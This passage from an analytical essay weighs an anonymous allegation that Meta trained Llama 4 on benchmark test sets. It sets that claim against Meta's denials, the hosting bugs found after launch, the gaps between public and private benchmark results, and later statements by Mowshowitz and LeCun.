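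Arena's finances may make strict limits on private testing less likely. In 2024 LMSYS said the project was funded by gifts with no conditions attached. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. If the companies Arena ranks also buy this service, a cap on testing would restrict its own customers.

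## The accusation of training on test sets and Meta's denial

The accusation that Meta trained on test sets began with one anonymous post by someone claiming to be a Meta employee who had worked on Llama 4. The day after the launch, the post appeared in Chinese on 1Point3Acres, a forum popular with Chinese people in North America, and a translation soon spread on Reddit and X.

Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* gives an English version. The writer said that the model still trailed the best open models after repeated training, and that company leaders had "suggested mixing various benchmark test sets into the post-training process" to get a result that looked acceptable. Post-training is the later, much smaller stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions. The writer also said that Meta might stop investing if the team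 missed a deadline at the end of April. They said they found the suggestion about test sets unacceptable, had resigned, and had asked Meta to leave their name off the Llama 4 technical report.

In this translation, the writer described a suggestion but did not say that anyone had acted on it or which benchmarks the leaders had in mind. Some retellings went further. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, for example, reported an allegation that Meta's leaders had mixed in the test sets.

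The writer offered no documents, messages or data as proof. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* called the post unverified and noted that many readers doubted it was authentic. Outsiders could check only one detail, the claim that Meta's vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason. In Neowin's translation, the writer had "heard" this, but the version FastML quoted states it as fact.

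Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, was indeed leaving, but she had announced it on 1 April, before the launch, so anyone inventing the post could have known about her departure. She led Meta's fundamental research group, not the generative AI organisation that built Llama 4. According to VentureBeat, she left with "nothing but admiration and deep gratitude" for her managers and promoted Llama 4 on the weekend of its release. Departing executives are usually polite, but her promotion of Llama 4 suggests that she did not resign over it.

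In *Deep Learning, Deep Scandal*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, gave the rumour more credit. He said he could not vouch for it but thought two facts seemed to corroborate it: users were disappointed with Llama 4, and Pineau, whom he knew as a defender of honest research, had quit. Neither fact supports the rumour much, because her resignation was already public and a weak model would have disappointed users whether or not Meta had cheated.

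### The denials

At least one Meta employee replied under his own name. DataFunTalk's *Meta AI VP Responds to Llama 4 Controversies* reports that Licheng Yu, a research manager, denied in the comments that the team had overfitted to test sets. Yu had led text and image reinforcement learning for Maverick and Scout, so he was well placed to know about at least part of post-training, the stage in question, but he also had an interest in defending his own work. The report is a second-hand summary and not a careful one, since it lists Llama 4 as having 20 trillion parameters, ten times as many as even Behemoth.

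Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, gave the company's main response on 7 April. He denied that Meta had trained on test sets, writing "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He blamed the poor results on the hosting services and expected them to need several days to get their implementations working, because Meta had released the models "as soon as they were ready".

Outsiders could test the explanation about hosting because they had the weights, but they could not test the denial without the training data. Al-Dahle denied only deliberate training on test sets. He did not discuss whether benchmark questions had entered the data by accident or how often Meta's teams had adjusted the models after looking at their scores.

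### How an exam score can become inflated

Benchmark questions can contaminate a model's training data even if the developer doesn't deliberately train on test sets. Meta trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens and Scout on about 40 trillion, much of it publicly available text. People copy benchmark questions into papers, code repositories and forum threads, so a training set this large will include some of them unless the developer filters them out.

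Repeated tuning against test scores can inflate a result even if no test question ever reaches the training data. A team changes something, runs the benchmarks, keeps the change if the scores go up, and starts again. Some of the changes it keeps will have helped only on those particular questions. Like best-of-N selection on Arena, this also rewards luck, and the effect depends on the length of the exam. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and Meta reported 69.8% for Maverick. The standard error of that score is

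√(0.698 × 0.302 / 198) ≈ 3.3 percentage points

If 20 versions were equally good, the best score among them would on average be about 1.9 standard errors, or 6 points, too high. The excess would be somewhat smaller if the versions shared many of their mistakes, which is likely. On MMLU-Pro, a broader exam with about 12,000 questions, picking the best of 20 would add less than one point.

A developer can measure contamination by searching its training data for the text of the benchmarks. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which scores what companies disclose about their models, gave Meta no credit on this point for Llama 4. Meta had not published any measurement of the overlap between its training data and its tests, its methods for filtering the data, or the code and prompts needed to reproduce its evaluations. It also had not named any outside party with direct access to the data.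 Meta may have measured the overlap privately, but people outside the company cannot check.

Without the training data, researchers have to look for signs in the model's behaviour, such as whether it predicts the wording of test questions unusually well or does much worse when the questions change. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a public set of competition problems, and wrote two new versions of each. In the simple version, the original method still works, so a model that solves the original but fails this version may have memorised the answer. In the hard version, a small change means the original method no longer works. A model that fails only the hard version may have learned the method but applied it without noticing the change.

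After repeated tuning, by contrast, the model would score better on the old questions than on new ones of the same kind, but would show no sign of having memorised them.

None of these tests can distinguish deliberate test-set training from accidental contamination, because a memorised question looks the same either way. Researchers can be certain how a question got in only when they control the training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, for instance, trained its own models on web text mixed with a chosen number of copies of MATH. For Llama 4, proof would have to come from Meta's records or from a witness willing to be identified. Test questions found in the post-training data would be much harder to explain as an accident than questions found in the web text, because developers assemble post-training data far more selectively.

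Meta's earlier models give some reason to suspect contamination. Beebom describes a study that found more than half of the test samples from several major benchmarks in the pretraining data of Llama 1. Susan Zhang, a former Meta researcher who had moved to Google DeepMind, joked during the Llama 4 dispute that Meta should cite this "previous work". The study doesn't show that anyone put the samples there on purpose, and Meta may have filtered its data better by the time of Llama 4.

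### What faulty hosting explains

Al-Dahle was right that many early tests had used faulty software. Unsloth, a company that adapts open models to run on smaller machines, lists several errors that developers found after the launch. One was in a step that rescales the queries and keys that the model uses to relate words to one another. The software treated all the attention heads, which do this work in parallel, as a single group. Correcting this raised an MMLU-Pro score by about three points. Unsloth does not name the model, but the numbers fit Scout, for which Meta had reported 74.3%.

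Digits, an accounting-software company, found a similar improvement on its own tests. It reports in *Significant Performance Improvements in Llama-4-Scout with Latest vLLM Updates* that Scout first scored below Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B. After updates to vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, Scout scored above it, although it also made up slightly more answers than before.

Some of Llama 4's low scores came from how its answers were graded. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm that combines seven exams into one index, raised Llama 4's scores after it began to accept "The best answer is A" as a valid multiple-choice answer. According to Unsloth, the prompts for one of Llama 3's exams had used the phrase "The best answer is", so Llama 4 may have picked it up from Meta's own exam format. If so, Meta had trained the model with exams in mind,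 but a model can learn how to phrase an answer without having seen the questions.

| What changed | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention error corrected | Probably Scout, MMLU-Pro | 68.6% | 71.5% |
| vLLM updated | Scout, Digits' own tests | 46.4% | 51.9% |
| More answer formats accepted | Scout, Artificial Analysis index | 36 | 43 |
| More answer formats accepted | Maverick, Artificial Analysis index | 49 | 50 |

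Scout accounted for most of these gains. Maverick, the model at the centre of the dispute, gained one point from the new grading. Its first score was already higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and lower than DeepSeek V3's, so it had not done badly on these exams.

With the software working properly, the released Maverick came within a percentage point of Meta's reported scores on at least two benchmarks. In vLLM's tests, it scored between 80.2% and 80.4% on MMLU-Pro, where Meta had reported 80.5%, and between 89.3% and 89.4% on ChartQA, a test of reading charts, where Meta had reported 90%. Meta's engineers helped with the implementation and its evaluation, so the check was not fully independent. But anyone can repeat it, and it is good evidence that these two scores, unlike the one from Arena, came from the model people could download. It doesn't rule out training on test sets, because a model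 that had memorised the test answers would get the same score again.

### Results that hosting does not explain

Maverick scored only 15.6% on Aider's polyglot benchmark, solving about 35 of its 225 programming tasks. In *Llama 4 - 10M Context? Coding? Decent Follow-up?* (2025), the developer Maxim Saplin compares this with 16.4% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model less than a tenth of Maverick's size, and 60.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The known corrections added one to seven points, so faulty hosting could hardly account for the 45-point gap between Maverick and Claude.

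Saplin also found that Maverick beat Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on the coding part of LiveBench. That result is harder to attribute to memorised answers, because LiveBench's makers regularly add new questions to limit overlap with training data. Aider tests different skills, requiring a model to edit files in several programming languages and return its changes in a format that a program can apply. Maverick may have been good at short, self-contained problems and poor at this kind of work.

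Maverick scored 4% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, and zero on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-1 score was not unusual when it came out. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists the same two scores for a model that OpenAI released on 14 April 2025. Epoch AI's overall index, which combines many benchmarks, ranked Maverick 15th of 101 models at its release. By November 2026, the leading models had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

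Long texts were a clearer weakness. Meta had advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens at once and Maverick one million. Fiction.live, a site for interactive fiction, tests whether models can follow a story's events and keep track of what each character knows. The Decoder reported that at 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Saplin cautioned that Fiction.live had published neither its code nor a technical description of the test. Hosting may also have contributed to the low scores, because one of the errors on Unsloth's list concerned the settings that tell Scout where each word stands in a text. Even so, Maverick was so far behind Gemini that it was probably bad at this task.

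These poor results are weak evidence of cheating. Test-set training raises scores on the exams that a developer has targeted, and does not by itself make a model bad at editing code or reading novels. Maverick had also had a fairly small training run. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, it took

6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

or about a seventeenth of what Meta had spent on Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. Maverick also learned from Behemoth's outputs, which this figure leaves out, but it would not have been surprising if such a model had fallen short of the best.

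Better results on public tests than on private ones would be more suspicious, and Vals AI's *Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout evaluated on all benchmarks!* (2025) reported such a gap two days after the launch. Maverick ranked fifth of 27 models on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, whose questions anyone can download. On the tests that Vals AI described as private, it ranked 28th of 34 on tax questions, 37th of 54 on contract law and last of 32 on MedQA. Contamination or repeated tuning could explain this gap, but a hosting fault would probably have lowered the public scores too.

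But so does the more innocent explanation that Meta concentrated on science and mathematics and neglected tax and law. Maverick's last place on MedQA also fits poorly with contamination. A well-known set of medical exam questions with that name is public, and if Vals AI used it, Maverick came last on a test that could easily have been in its training data. Scout showed hardly any gap to explain, since its three best public results were all around the middle of the table.

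### Mowshowitz's assessment

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected most of these results in a LessWrong post that week. He judged Meta harshly but thought the anonymous accusation was probably false. He doubted that Meta would go so far, and he didn't think it would have needed to, because a developer that trains on more than 22 trillion tokens has to work hard to keep benchmarks out of the data.

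He therefore considered contamination likely. He wrote that one piece of evidence "sure looks like cheating" but did not show intent. The same evidence can appear if a company cares too little about keeping the tests out of its training data, or if it keeps adjusting a model until its test scores rise. He wrote that he would once have doubted that Meta would let this happen but now doubted it less, partly because he thought the company had broken similar norms before and had little to fear if it did so again.

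He attributed the Arena result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. In his view, Meta had tuned the model for Arena or a similar ranking of answers, and the resulting model won votes but was unbearable for him to read. He didn't know whether Meta had also cheated outright to get the ranking. He opened a prediction market on the question, though he expected that nobody would ever find out.

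Mowshowitz also thought that Meta had picked flattering benchmarks and competitors. He noted that Artificial Analysis had confirmed Meta's scores only on the tests Meta had chosen. FastML points out that Meta's launch chart of performance against price left out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 20 points higher on Arena.

He concluded that nobody should trust Meta's statements about its models' abilities until the company had earned that trust back. He no longer counted Meta among the leading developers, among whom he included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Even without the anonymous post, the Arena episode and the selective comparisons are enough to justify checking Meta's claims independently, though the evidence from vLLM suggests that at least two of its benchmark scores would have passed such a check.

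### LeCun's statement and the aftermath

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*, which quotes the interview, presented this as confirmation that Meta had manipulated the benchmarks.

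LeCun confirmed that Meta had used different variants for different tests. He did not mention training on test questions, so his words do not support the anonymous post. He also did not run the team. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was leaving to start a company built on a rival approach, and he considered large language models a dead end. Still, a senior scientist at the company would have heard a lot from colleagues, and his account fits what Meta had already admitted about Arena. He may have meant only that case. If Meta used other unreleased variants, he did not say on which benchmarks, and vLLM's results make MMLU-Pro and ChartQA unlikely.

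LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg "was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Many people had left, he said, and more would follow. In June 2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal, and put him in charge of a new laboratory for its most advanced models. It is not clear how much of Zuckerberg's anger was about the benchmarks and how much was about a disappointing model. In his interview with Patel, Zuckerberg had spoken quite casually about tuning Maverick for Arena.

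Meta's benchmark scores drew suspicion again in October 2026, when it released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. BridgeMind, a group of developers, asked Muse Wonder to program a lava lamp with a glass shell and moving lava, and got a red cylinder. It accused Meta of "benchmaxxing", or optimising for benchmarks at the expense of other tasks. Wang replied that Meta had not explicitly trained the model on 3D demonstrations. Leiphone's *Muse Wonder 建模大翻车，亚历山大·王辩护遭马斯克无情补刀* pointed out that Meta's own documentation had listed 3D tasks as a weakness, that some of the best scores belonged to the Full version, and that one failed task cannot prove overfitting. The dispute is not evidence of how Meta trained Llama 4.
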